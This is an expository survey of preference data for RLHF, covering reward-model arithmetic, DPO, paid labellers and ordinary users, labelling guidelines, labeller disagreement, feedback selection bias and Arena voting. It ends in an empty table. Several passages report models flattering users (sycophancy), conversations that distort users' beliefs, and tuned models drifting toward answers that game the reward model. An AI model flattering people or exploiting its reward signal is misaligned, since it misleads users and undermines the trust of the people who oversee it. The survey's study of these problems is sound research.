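# Preference data for language model tuning: paid labellers, ordinary users and shifts in judgement over time

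## What preference labels are and why their origin matters

A preference label records a person's judgement that one answer from a language model is better than another, or that a single answer is good or bad. Developers use these labels to tune a model that continues text into one that answers questions in a way people like. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is now one of several stages in finishing a model.

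The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows the effect of tuning with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only learned to predict text, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Preference labels account for only part of this difference. Training on example answers teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and preference labels then mostly change its style, including warmth, length, layout and what to leave out.

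Developers rely on human judgement because nobody has a formula for a kind reply or a clear explanation. Most people can pick the better of two replies even if they couldn't have written either. Language models now supply many of these judgements too. Lambert reports that the balance between human and machine labels behind the latest models is unknown, though the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

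Some preference data comes from paid labellers, whom a company hires to judge answers under written instructions. Some comes from users, who give feedback while using a product for their own purposes, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers, or a complaint in the next message. When labellers and users choose between two answers, their choices are stored in the same form (a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer), and standard training treats them alike.

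### From a comparison to a tuned model

OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced the starting model for the later steps. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each pair of answers in a ranking is a preference label, so ranking four answers produces 6 labels and ranking nine produces 36.

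From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model: a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and, instead of writing text, outputs a single number. The training relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a judge will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 13 and 12 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference.

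Training reverses this calculation, inferring scores from choices. The loss for each label is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response already scores higher and large when it scores lower. With a gap of 1 in favour of A, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. At this gap, each label for A pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, and each label for B pushes it back with a force of 0.73. If 73 labels in 100 favour A, those pushes cancel and the gap settles near 1. The size of the gap is therefore an estimate of how often judges would disagree.

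In the last stage the starting model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the writing model towards higher scores. No person judged an answer in this loop. The objective also contained a penalty for moving far from the starting model:

average score − β × (divergence of the tuned model from the starting model)

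The KL divergence measures how much the model's probabilities for possible continuations have changed, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data. Without it, the tuned model can drift towards answers whose high scores are meaningless, or produce only a few answers that always score well.

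They also give the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which tuning multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). If β is 0.1, for example, a score gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, even though it corresponds to judges who split only 52.5 to 47.5. A gap of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution, but the arithmetic shows how a slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the model.

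Direct preference optimisation uses the same relation in reverse. It replaces each answer's score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model. Developers can then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

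Developers often collect labels and train on them more than once. Lambert describes a widely held belief that preference labels work best as on-policy data, meaning labels on answers from the current version or family of the model in training, but he adds that the evidence for this is thinly documented. If the belief is right, a company has to go back to people for new labels over weeks or months, and the people may have changed in the meantime.

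### The assumption of one stable preference

Both routes to a tuned model depend on the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes assumptions about the judge. Lambert describes every item as having a fixed "latent strength", which people's choices reflect with some noise. Rafailov and colleagues express the same idea as a hidden reward that generates the preferences, from which the developer has a static dataset of samples. That reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who judged, at what hour, or after how many other answers. A developer could add the judge's state as an input, but the standard reward model doesn't include it.

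So the 73% could come from a hundred people who each choose A about 73% of the time, from 73 people who firmly prefer A and 27 who firmly prefer B, or from a team that chose A all morning and had mostly switched to B by late afternoon. The formula gives a gap of 1 in every case. Repeated labels on the same pair would help distinguish these cases, but because of cost, OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labelled by only one contractor. A reward model trained on such data has to infer how often people disagree from the choices different people made between different, roughly similar answers.

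Lambert nonetheless calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well. This may be because random changes in judgement shrink the estimated gap between two answers without changing which one comes out ahead. Changes that all go in the same direction are a bigger problem, since collecting more labels of the same kind will not average them out.

A session is one sitting of labelling or, for a user, one continuous visit. Drift is when the standard a person applies shifts in a consistent direction over time. For example, a labeller who grows steadily less patient with long answers between nine o'clock and noon is drifting. Retest agreement is how often a person gives the same judgement when asked about the same item again. It can be low without drift if the person's changes of mind go in both directions and cancel out.

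Studies of preference labels more commonly report inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different people give the same judgement on the same item. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI considered these rates quite high for such a complex task. Some of the disagreement must reflect real differences between people, but some may come from individuals who would have answered differently on another day, and only retesting the same people can separate the two.

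### Who gives the labels

Preference labels come from long-term contractors, crowdworkers who pick up tasks on an online marketplace, volunteers on public comparison sites, and people using a product. The best-known comparison site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors see answers from two models side by side and vote for one or declare a tie. Products collect labels through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by occasionally showing two answers and asking which is better. Lambert notes that some companies train on these product labels and others use them only to compare models.

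A labeller who wrote the prompt knows what it was for, but InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged prompts they had not written. Many came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to guess what the customer wanted and skip the prompt if they could not tell. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the guess could differ from what the customer meant, and that labellers could not see the context in which the answer would be read. For an early assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with the model and choose the better of two replies. These crowdworkers did not have to guess what a prompt was for, but a conversation started as paid work may differ from one the same person would have started anyway, whereas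 product users bring questions they actually have.

Instructions vary just as much. OpenAI wrote detailed guidance and answered contractors' questions in a shared chat room, whereas Anthropic largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, though it did tell them that lying is not helpful. Product users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down typically have no guidance beyond the button. Instructions may also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions partly because the company had told contractors to reward humility about what one can know, but they did not test this explanation.

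Paid labellers and ordinary users also have different incentives. Labellers receive their wages whether or not the answer would have helped anyone. The terms of pay may matter too, since Anthropic found it easier to encourage high-quality interactions on Upwork, a freelance marketplace where it could easily pay by the hour instead of by the task. That was an impression of conversation quality, and it does not establish that hourly pay produces different preferences. Users benefit from a good answer but have little reason to report whether it was good.

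Contractors may differ most from volunteers and product users in how many answers they judge. About 40 contractors worked full-time on InstructGPT, and OpenAI kept the team small so that it could communicate closely with them. If they had shared the 33,000 ranked prompts equally, each would have ranked answers to roughly 800 prompts, which comes to between 5,000 and 30,000 pairwise labels per person. Comparable counts for volunteers and product users are hard to find. Lambert likens side-by-side comparisons in products to the tests that technology companies run on small portions of their traffic, so a typical user presumably sees few of them in a session. If judging many answers in a row changes how a person judges, full-time contractors are the most likely to show it.

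### Lambert's open questions

In his textbook, Lambert groups these uncertainties under the heading "data collection contexts". He asks whether preferences from a professional setting transfer to the people who will use the model, and how professionals compare with volunteers. He also asks whether crowdworkers told to apply a given set of preferences do so or follow their own values, and "How does repetitive labeling of preference data shift one's preferences?" He lists the effect of the interface too, which researchers have also studied little.

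The questions appeared before the book, in almost identical words, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). The paper traces the ideas behind the method from seventeenth-century logic through utility theory to modern control engineering. It distinguishes assumptions, the explicit premises of an academic literature, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt without stating them. The questions about context fall under the presumption that reward functions remain a sound target for optimisation even though people's preferences shift with time and circumstance.

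Lambert and colleagues question this assumption on historical grounds. Reinforcement learning grew up around problems such as games and the control of machines, in which the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. RLHF kept the optimisation methods but replaced that fixed reward with human preferences, which drift. In one of their examples, a labeller's preferences shift over a long sequence of items, but the training procedure treats every judgement as independent. They present this as a gap in the theory, and did not measure how large the shift is or whether it occurs in the labelling of model answers. The same wording appears in the September 2026 edition of the textbook, but this is weak evidence that nobody has settled the matter, because textbooks tend to carry old passages forward.

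Outsiders have had little preference data to study. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he says instead that "very few" open models meet the standard, and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. The difference probably depends on how strictly one reads "fully open". Contracts with labelling companies often forbid buyers to publish the data, so a laboratory that wanted to release its labels might not be free to. For the leading commercial models, outsiders cannot compare the instructions labellers received with the labels they gave, or either with the behaviour of the finished model.

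## How paid labellers arrive at a preference

Developers usually buy preference labels from a vendor such as Scale AI or Surge AI, which recruits labellers and manages their work. The developer and vendor sign a contract and agree on written instructions, and the labels then arrive in batches over several weeks. Before a labeller compares any answers, other people have already chosen who will judge them and tried to define what "better" means.

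### Recruitment and screening

OpenAI hired contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, and chose them partly for how closely their judgements matched those of its own researchers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates flagged sensitive prompts and ranked several model answers by overall quality, and the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many of these topics and groups, but could not legally hire by demographic group.

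*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and gather data for language models, collects what OpenAI disclosed about its labelling team. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary questionnaire, about 75% were under 35 and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The survey found no comparable information for GPT-4 or later work.

For WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web before answering, OpenAI gave candidate labellers a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and had every labeller do the same ones, to monitor how well labellers agreed with them and with each other. *WebGPT* (2021) reports 56 contractors, but the five most productive supplied around half the data, so a model trained on those labels learned largely from a few people's preferences.

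Screening labellers by agreement removes careless people, but also careful people who prefer different answers. OpenAI could check whether this mattered for InstructGPT because it also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and used none of their labels for training. These labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original team. They also agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did, which suggests that screening did not cause the agreement, though the two groups may not have judged equally difficult answers.

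In a further test, OpenAI divided the labellers who had supplied training data into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and predicted the choices of the fifth, then repeated this with each group left out in turn. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by labellers whose data they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data they had. The gap was under three percentage points, so the models must have learned mostly preferences that the labellers shared.

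Both tests checked transfer from one set of paid labellers to another. The new labellers came through the same vendors, did the same job for the same client, and worked on prompts that other people had written. If the agreement came from the instructions, any group that read them would reproduce it, but users, who never read them, might not. OpenAI did not test transfer to users, which would have meant predicting the choices of people who asked the questions because they needed the answers.

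### Six weeks of batches

Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers labels every week for six weeks. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and developers have to book specialists in mathematics or coding well in advance. Developers often cannot just postpone the work, even if a later version of the model would give more useful comparisons.

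In the first weeks, labellers get used to the instructions while the developer inspects the early labels and narrows down what it is asking for. Lambert expects developers to throw out a larger share of these early batches because of quality problems. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the new labels improving its model. If they don't, the contract still continues, and labellers spend the last weeks comparing answers from a model the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data probably never reaches a final model.

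When a developer discards early batches, most of the remaining labels come from people with weeks of practice in applying its standard. The discarded labels include careless ones, ones that followed an instruction the developer later rewrote, and ones that reflect what a labeller thought before being corrected. The labellers' judgement may still change after calibration.

The form on which labellers record a choice also removes information. A five-point scale lets them mark either response as much better or slightly better, or the two as equal. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forced a choice. Like other developers, Anthropic reduced the answers to a win or loss before training its reward model, so the label was the same whether the labeller had hesitated or seen a large difference.

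### Guidelines and Project Lily

Instructions for labellers are often long, with rules for unusual cases and an order of priority for conflicting aims. They also cover contentious topics. Inc. magazine obtained a set of Surge AI's safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024. Futurism reports that they cover medical advice, sexually explicit content, hate speech and violence, among other subjects.

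*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, and sometimes whole conversations. The investigation, published by the news site 404 Media, draws on leaked documents and an interview with someone who works on the prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. The ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

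One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists emojis, patronising tones, flattery and stock "AI-speak" among the things contractors watch for. ChatGPT may write that it found information but may not claim experience it lacks, such as by giving a cooking tip "as a chef". Contractors flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, so a high score mostly means that an answer suits the presumed request and reads well.

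It can be hard for a contractor to tell what a user wanted. A user who asks whether employers often withdraw job offers may want to know their legal position, may be looking for reassurance, or may be an employer about to withdraw an offer. The contractor has to guess which, and also how much the user already knows and what tone they would welcome. The dashboard sometimes helps by including a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for before. OpenAI acknowledges that its privacy filter can remove too much as well as too little, so the filter may hide details that would help.

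Because contractors write down what they think the user wants before they rate the answers, a wrong guess can affect every score for that prompt. Answers that address the user's real question may lose to answers that address a different one. In the process Cox describes, nobody asks the user whether the summary is right. The interviewee doubted that users imagine contractors reading their conversations.

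A reviewer quoted by Tom's Hardware called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. This is one person's account of one project, and changing guidelines are normal. OpenAI revised InstructGPT's throughout the project as its researchers understood the task better. But a revision can lead a contractor to give a four where they once gave a six, even if their taste hasn't changed. Unless the developer records the revision, the data used to train the reward model won't show that the rule changed. When guidelines contradict themselves, the contractor has to use personal judgement to decide which rule to follow.

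### Following instructions or following one's own taste

Lambert asks whether labellers apply the preferences they are given or their own values. An experiment could test this fairly directly. Researchers would randomly assign labellers to instructions favouring either brevity or thoroughness, for example, and have everyone judge the same pairs of answers. The more the two groups' choices differed in line with their instructions, the more labellers would be following those instructions rather than their own taste. Each labeller could also record which answer they would want themselves and which the guidelines favour. The available evidence is less direct than such an experiment would provide.

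*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two public datasets. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, the researchers found that people favoured opposite answers on 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's. They read samples of these disagreements and classified the causes, allowing more than one per case. In MultiPref, length contributed to 38% of cases, layout to 20%, an ambiguous prompt to 20%, and errors in the answers to 14%.

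So labellers doing the same task still differed by taste, at least where the task left length and layout open. The study doesn't show what would happen if the instructions settled those points, as some of Project Lily's rules are meant to. The researchers inferred the causes from reading the answers, without asking the labellers for their reasons, and agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied.

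In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) deliberately gave vague instructions to 33 graduate students in computer science, who had an hour of interactive training but no definition of "quality". Two students judged each of 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half from its helpfulness portion and half from its harmlessness portion. At different times, each student scored single answers from one to five and chose between two answers, with "no preference" allowed.

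In the choice format, two students picked the same option 59% of the time. Some of that would happen by luck. The students chose A in 43% of cases, B in 37% and neither in 20%, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would match about 36% of the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev used a weighted version, which counts A against B as a worse mismatch than A against "no preference". They got 0.40 when people chose directly and 0.38 when preferences were inferred from the single scores, so asking people to choose did not make them agree noticeably more than asking them to score.

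The study also compared students' choices with the preferences implied by their own scores. The two matched 60% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. By raw percentage, students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as they agreed with a classmate using the same format. This casts some doubt on the idea that labels record a fixed preference, although it does not measure retest agreement, because the format changed along with the occasion.

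Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that most items that divided students in one format did not divide them in the other. They concluded that disagreement depends more on the format than on the item. This conclusion may be too strong, because two labels per item are a noisy measure of how contentious it is, and noise alone would reduce the overlap. Every student received the same generic instructions, so the study could not measure how much precise instructions would have helped.

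*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, warns that unclear instructions can bias labels systematically as well as make them noisier. Lambert's examples of known biases suggest how this happens. People tend to reward longer answers and answers that flatter or agree with them. Developers often do not think to mention these habits in the guidelines, so a labeller can follow every written rule and still pass them on. Screening makes it even harder to tell whether labellers are following instructions or their own taste, because those chosen for agreeing with the researchers would probably have picked many of the same answers without instructions.

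### Experts and crowdworkers

Vendors charge for expertise, and the MultiPref dataset can help test whether experts prefer different answers from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer, describes the dataset as 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts, judged by a pool of 227 people. Each pair has four labels, two from experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field) and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Besides an overall choice, each person gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and said how strong the preference was. *ResponseRank* reports ties in 26% of the labels after excluding the longest answers.

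Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for agreement between labellers in MultiPref, well below the students' 0.40, though the items and scale were different. The figure pools experts and crowdworkers. Two experts and two crowdworkers form six pairs, four of them mixed, so the pooled figure mostly describes agreement between the two groups. It cannot show whether experts agree among themselves more than crowdworkers do.

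Separating those pairs could help show whether the disagreements come from differences in expertise or taste. If experts agreed with each other more often than they agreed with crowdworkers, and more often than crowdworkers agreed with each other, expertise would probably be helping people see something in the answers. If all three kinds of pair agreed equally often, the disagreements would more likely be a matter of taste. The causes that Zhang and colleagues found suggest taste more than expertise, since a chemistry degree does not determine how long an answer should be. Expertise could matter more in the 14% of disagreements that involved errors, and it would presumably matter more in a dataset of difficult technical questions than in MultiPref, whose prompts come mainly from ordinary requests to chatbots.

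The COMEDI study does not help here, despite its subject, because all its human labellers were graduate students on the same course and its other comparison was between people and language models.

### Time pressure and unclear standards

Conditions vary widely among paid labellers. Project Lily reportedly pays over $50 an hour. Nieman Lab describes a freelance journalist who rates real, anonymised chats on the platform Outlier, mostly in 30-minute blocks, on projects that usually pay $17 to $20 an hour. A blog post, *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), quotes the newspaper's interview with a contractor who rated output from Google's AI products. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, and said the pressure had led to panic attacks.

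The broadest figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity. It combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. These percentages may not hold for preference labellers in general, because the union campaigns for better conditions for these workers and because they include people who rate search results as well as model answers.

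None of these sources compares the labels people gave with and without enough time. Hurried labellers may rely on what they can see quickly, such as length, layout and the opening lines, and check fewer facts. Lambert mentions a known "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer influences the choice too much, and hurry would probably make it worse. WebGPT's developers thought their comparisons were too difficult to break into quick, repeatable pieces, and paid labellers by the hour instead of by the task.

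The union's report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a complaint. Labellers who don't know how a reviewer will grade them have a reason to choose the answer they expect the reviewer to approve of, even if they prefer the other. Their label would then be a prediction of the reviewer's preference. Different pay or incentive schemes might change this, but the survey did not test any.

### Labellers who use AI

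Some contractors have used a language model to make the judgement for them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with contractors on several projects, which can together include more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one called this common. Another admitted using it and showed what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors interviewed, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

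These accounts show that some labellers use AI models in their work, but not how many. Contractors who check other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, machine-like punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which one document calls unreliable. Most of these signs appear in the written critiques, so a labeller who asked a model which answer was better but wrote the critique unaided would leave little trace beyond the time taken.

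Agreement checks might not catch labellers who consult language models. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that agreement between language models, measured by weighted kappa, was above 0.8 for all but one pair. This was far higher than agreement among their students, while agreement between models and students was only moderate. If many labellers consulted similar models, their labels could become more consistent but less like human judgement. The study used small models and counted the answer to which a model assigned the higher probability as its preference, so the result may not apply to contractors who ask a current chatbot.

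Cox also spoke to a contractor for various AI companies who either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A few such people do limited damage if the rest are careful. Suppose careful labellers would choose A over B 73% of the time, a gap of about 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. If one label in ten is random, A's share falls to 70.7% and the gap to 0.88. If one in ten is deliberately reversed, the share falls to 68.4% and the gap to 0.77. A still comes out ahead in both cases. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

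## How users arrive at a preference

Users who rate an answer to their own question know what they wanted from it, whereas a contractor on Project Lily has to guess. Someone who asks for an email to their landlord knows what they have already tried, how angry they are and whether the landlord reads long messages, even if the prompt mentions none of this. Users can also test an answer by running the code or cooking the recipe, although many rate it, or decide not to, before they do.

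Users often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice when a model's answer is wrong. They may also want a particular answer. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was right may mark down a model that sides with the friend.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more.

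Users may penalise an assistant for being cold more than they reward it for being flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday tasks with an ordinary assistant, an objective one and two sycophantic ones. The ordinary assistant averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective one. Ratings of the sycophantic assistants did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one. Extra flattery may do little to raise ratings, or ordinary assistants may already flatter people enough. Participants were also more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective assistant. Losing confidence is useful to someone who was wrong, but training on these ratings would push the model away from causing it.

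### Schulman's question

Lambert describes an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. Having someone else judge might reduce sycophancy, because a stranger has no stake in the opinion that the model could flatter, but the stranger would have to guess what the writer wanted. In a conversation with several turns, someone also has to choose an answer before the next message can follow, and Lambert notes that this is hardly workable if the writer isn't allowed to choose.

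Separating the two roles may not be enough, since participants in the sycophancy studies preferred the sycophantic model by about the same margin in hypothetical situations as in live conversations. But they were presumably imagining themselves in those situations, and a detached judge might be less easily flattered.

A direct test would have prompt writers and strangers judge the same pairs of answers, after experts had marked the factual errors. Some prompts would state the writer's opinion and others would not. If writers chose wrong answers more often than strangers, but only when the prompt contained an opinion, sycophancy would be the likely cause. If the two groups also differed on prompts without an opinion, the writers' knowledge of what they meant would be a better explanation. A developer could also have the writer judge whether an answer fits the request and someone else check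 the facts, but would then have to decide how much each judgement counts.

### Thumbs

A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down rates one answer without seeing an alternative. The product can store the conversation, the answer and the rating. These records lack the pairs of answers that the Bradley–Terry formula needs, but Lambert mentions a method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), that trains directly on single answers marked good or bad. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the training signals for its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

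Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, say that users often give feedback on less than a few percent of interactions, and argue that dissatisfied users are overrepresented in it. The share of thumbs-up ratings therefore depends on both how many people liked an answer and how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users give feedback.

Suppose 10,000 people see answer A, which pleases 70% of them, and another 10,000 see answer B, which pleases 60%. Pleased users click 1% of the time and displeased users 3%. In the last row, B has a warmer tone, which doesn't please any more users but raises the click rate among those pleased with B to 3%.

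| Answer | Pleased users | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Thumbs-up share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| B | 6,000 | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| B, warmer | 6,000 | 180 | 120 | 60% |

When click rates are the same for both answers, the estimated shares of pleased users are far too low, but the answers are ranked correctly. The warmer tone reverses the ranking, even though A still pleases 1,000 more people. A model trained to predict thumbs ratings from these clicks would learn to score B higher, and collecting ten times as many clicks would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

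The effect of warmth in this example is invented, but data from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, fit the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. In the feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this had higher thumbs-up rates than the baseline. Users may have liked these conversations more, or those who liked them may have been more inclined to rate them, and thumbs data alone cannot show which. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues caution that a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise.

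Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco cite a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive but the estimated true quality was 83%. If the gap came only from differences in how often users clicked, displeased users would have been about nine and a half times as likely to click as pleased ones. The 83% comes from a correction they described in an earlier filing, so it isn't an independent check.

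Their correction groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by how often they occur instead of by how much feedback they attract. They tested it on simulated clicks, treating GPT-4's ratings as the true quality. The corrected estimates were off by 4 to 13 percentage points when they supplied rough information about how often people click each thumb. Without that information, the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points, because many combinations of quality and click rates produce the same clicks. In the table, for example, A's 44% could also come from an answer that pleases 44% of users, if pleased and displeased users are equally likely to click.

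### Choosing between two answers

When ChatGPT offers a user two answers, the user knows why they asked the question and can compare the two. Their choice is recorded in the same form as a paid labeller's. Lambert shows a pair he received, with answers so similar in content that his choice would have provided little information about either.

The product decides when to ask users to choose between two answers, so these choices should depend less than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do on how strongly an answer pleased or annoyed them. But users can ignore the request. If 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B, and those who prefer B are twice as likely to respond, B receives 57% of the recorded choices.

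Arena's public data are the best source on who votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors did not know which models they were judging, and could choose one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The votes came from about 492,000 identifiers derived from network addresses, an average of fewer than four votes per identifier. Addresses don't correspond exactly to people, since an office may share one and someone who travels may use several.

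Chen and colleagues found that the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes on pairs of models that did not change during the period. That comes to roughly 55 to 70 votes each over more than fifteen months, far fewer than the thousands of comparisons each InstructGPT contractor made.

Little else is public about Arena's voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later Arena release, with about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025, and reports that the votes are anonymous and carry no demographic data. The only clue to a voter's group is the language of the prompt. Nobody can check from these data whether the voters resemble the people who use chatbots at work or at home.

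*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared voters' choices with those of Berkeley graduate students, who judged 160 sampled comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers and used search engines to verify claims. The students agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time. Every comparison was between GPT-4-Turbo and a much weaker model, so agreement would probably be lower for more evenly matched models. The disagreements weren't necessarily voters' mistakes, because the students had not written the prompts and could have misread what the voters wanted.

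*RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller site that ran for four days at COLM, a conference on language models, and online. The site occasionally showed an off-topic answer as a check, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. But only 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes passed the other filters, which included whether the voter had had time to read both answers. An off-topic answer is easy to spot, so a voter could pass that check and still miss an error several paragraphs in. Many of these voters were presumably researchers, who may take more care than the general public.

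### Estimating how carefully users choose

A developer that wants to train on users' choices needs some way to tell careful ones from random clicks. It could insert test questions for contractors, but a product's users ask whatever they like. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having two models of unequal strength write the two answers. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random will choose it half the time. Their formula for a user's choice is:

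P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the proportion of all people who would prefer A's answer to that prompt. The user's attentiveness, η, runs from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. The average of p over a user's prompts is μ, the stronger model's overall win rate. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and one choosing at random 50%. If both answers came from the same model, μ would be 0.5 and all three users would choose each answer about half the time.

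Cai and Li estimate each user's attentiveness from how often the user chose the stronger model, without using the prompts or the answers. Their expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users. It uses that guess and each user's choices to calculate how probable each level of attentiveness is for that user. It then revises the guess to fit those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The developer discards the labels of users who seem inattentive and trains on the rest.

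Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who labelled 50 pairs each. For each pair, a user either picked the answer that a reward model scored higher or tossed a coin, with the odds set by that user's attentiveness. The answers came from two models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion. Cai and Li then trained another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by direct preference optimisation, using either all the labels or only those from the 80% of users ranked most attentive. They measured how often the model's answers after training beat its answers before training.

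| Source of prompts | Simulated users | Win rate, all labels | Win rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
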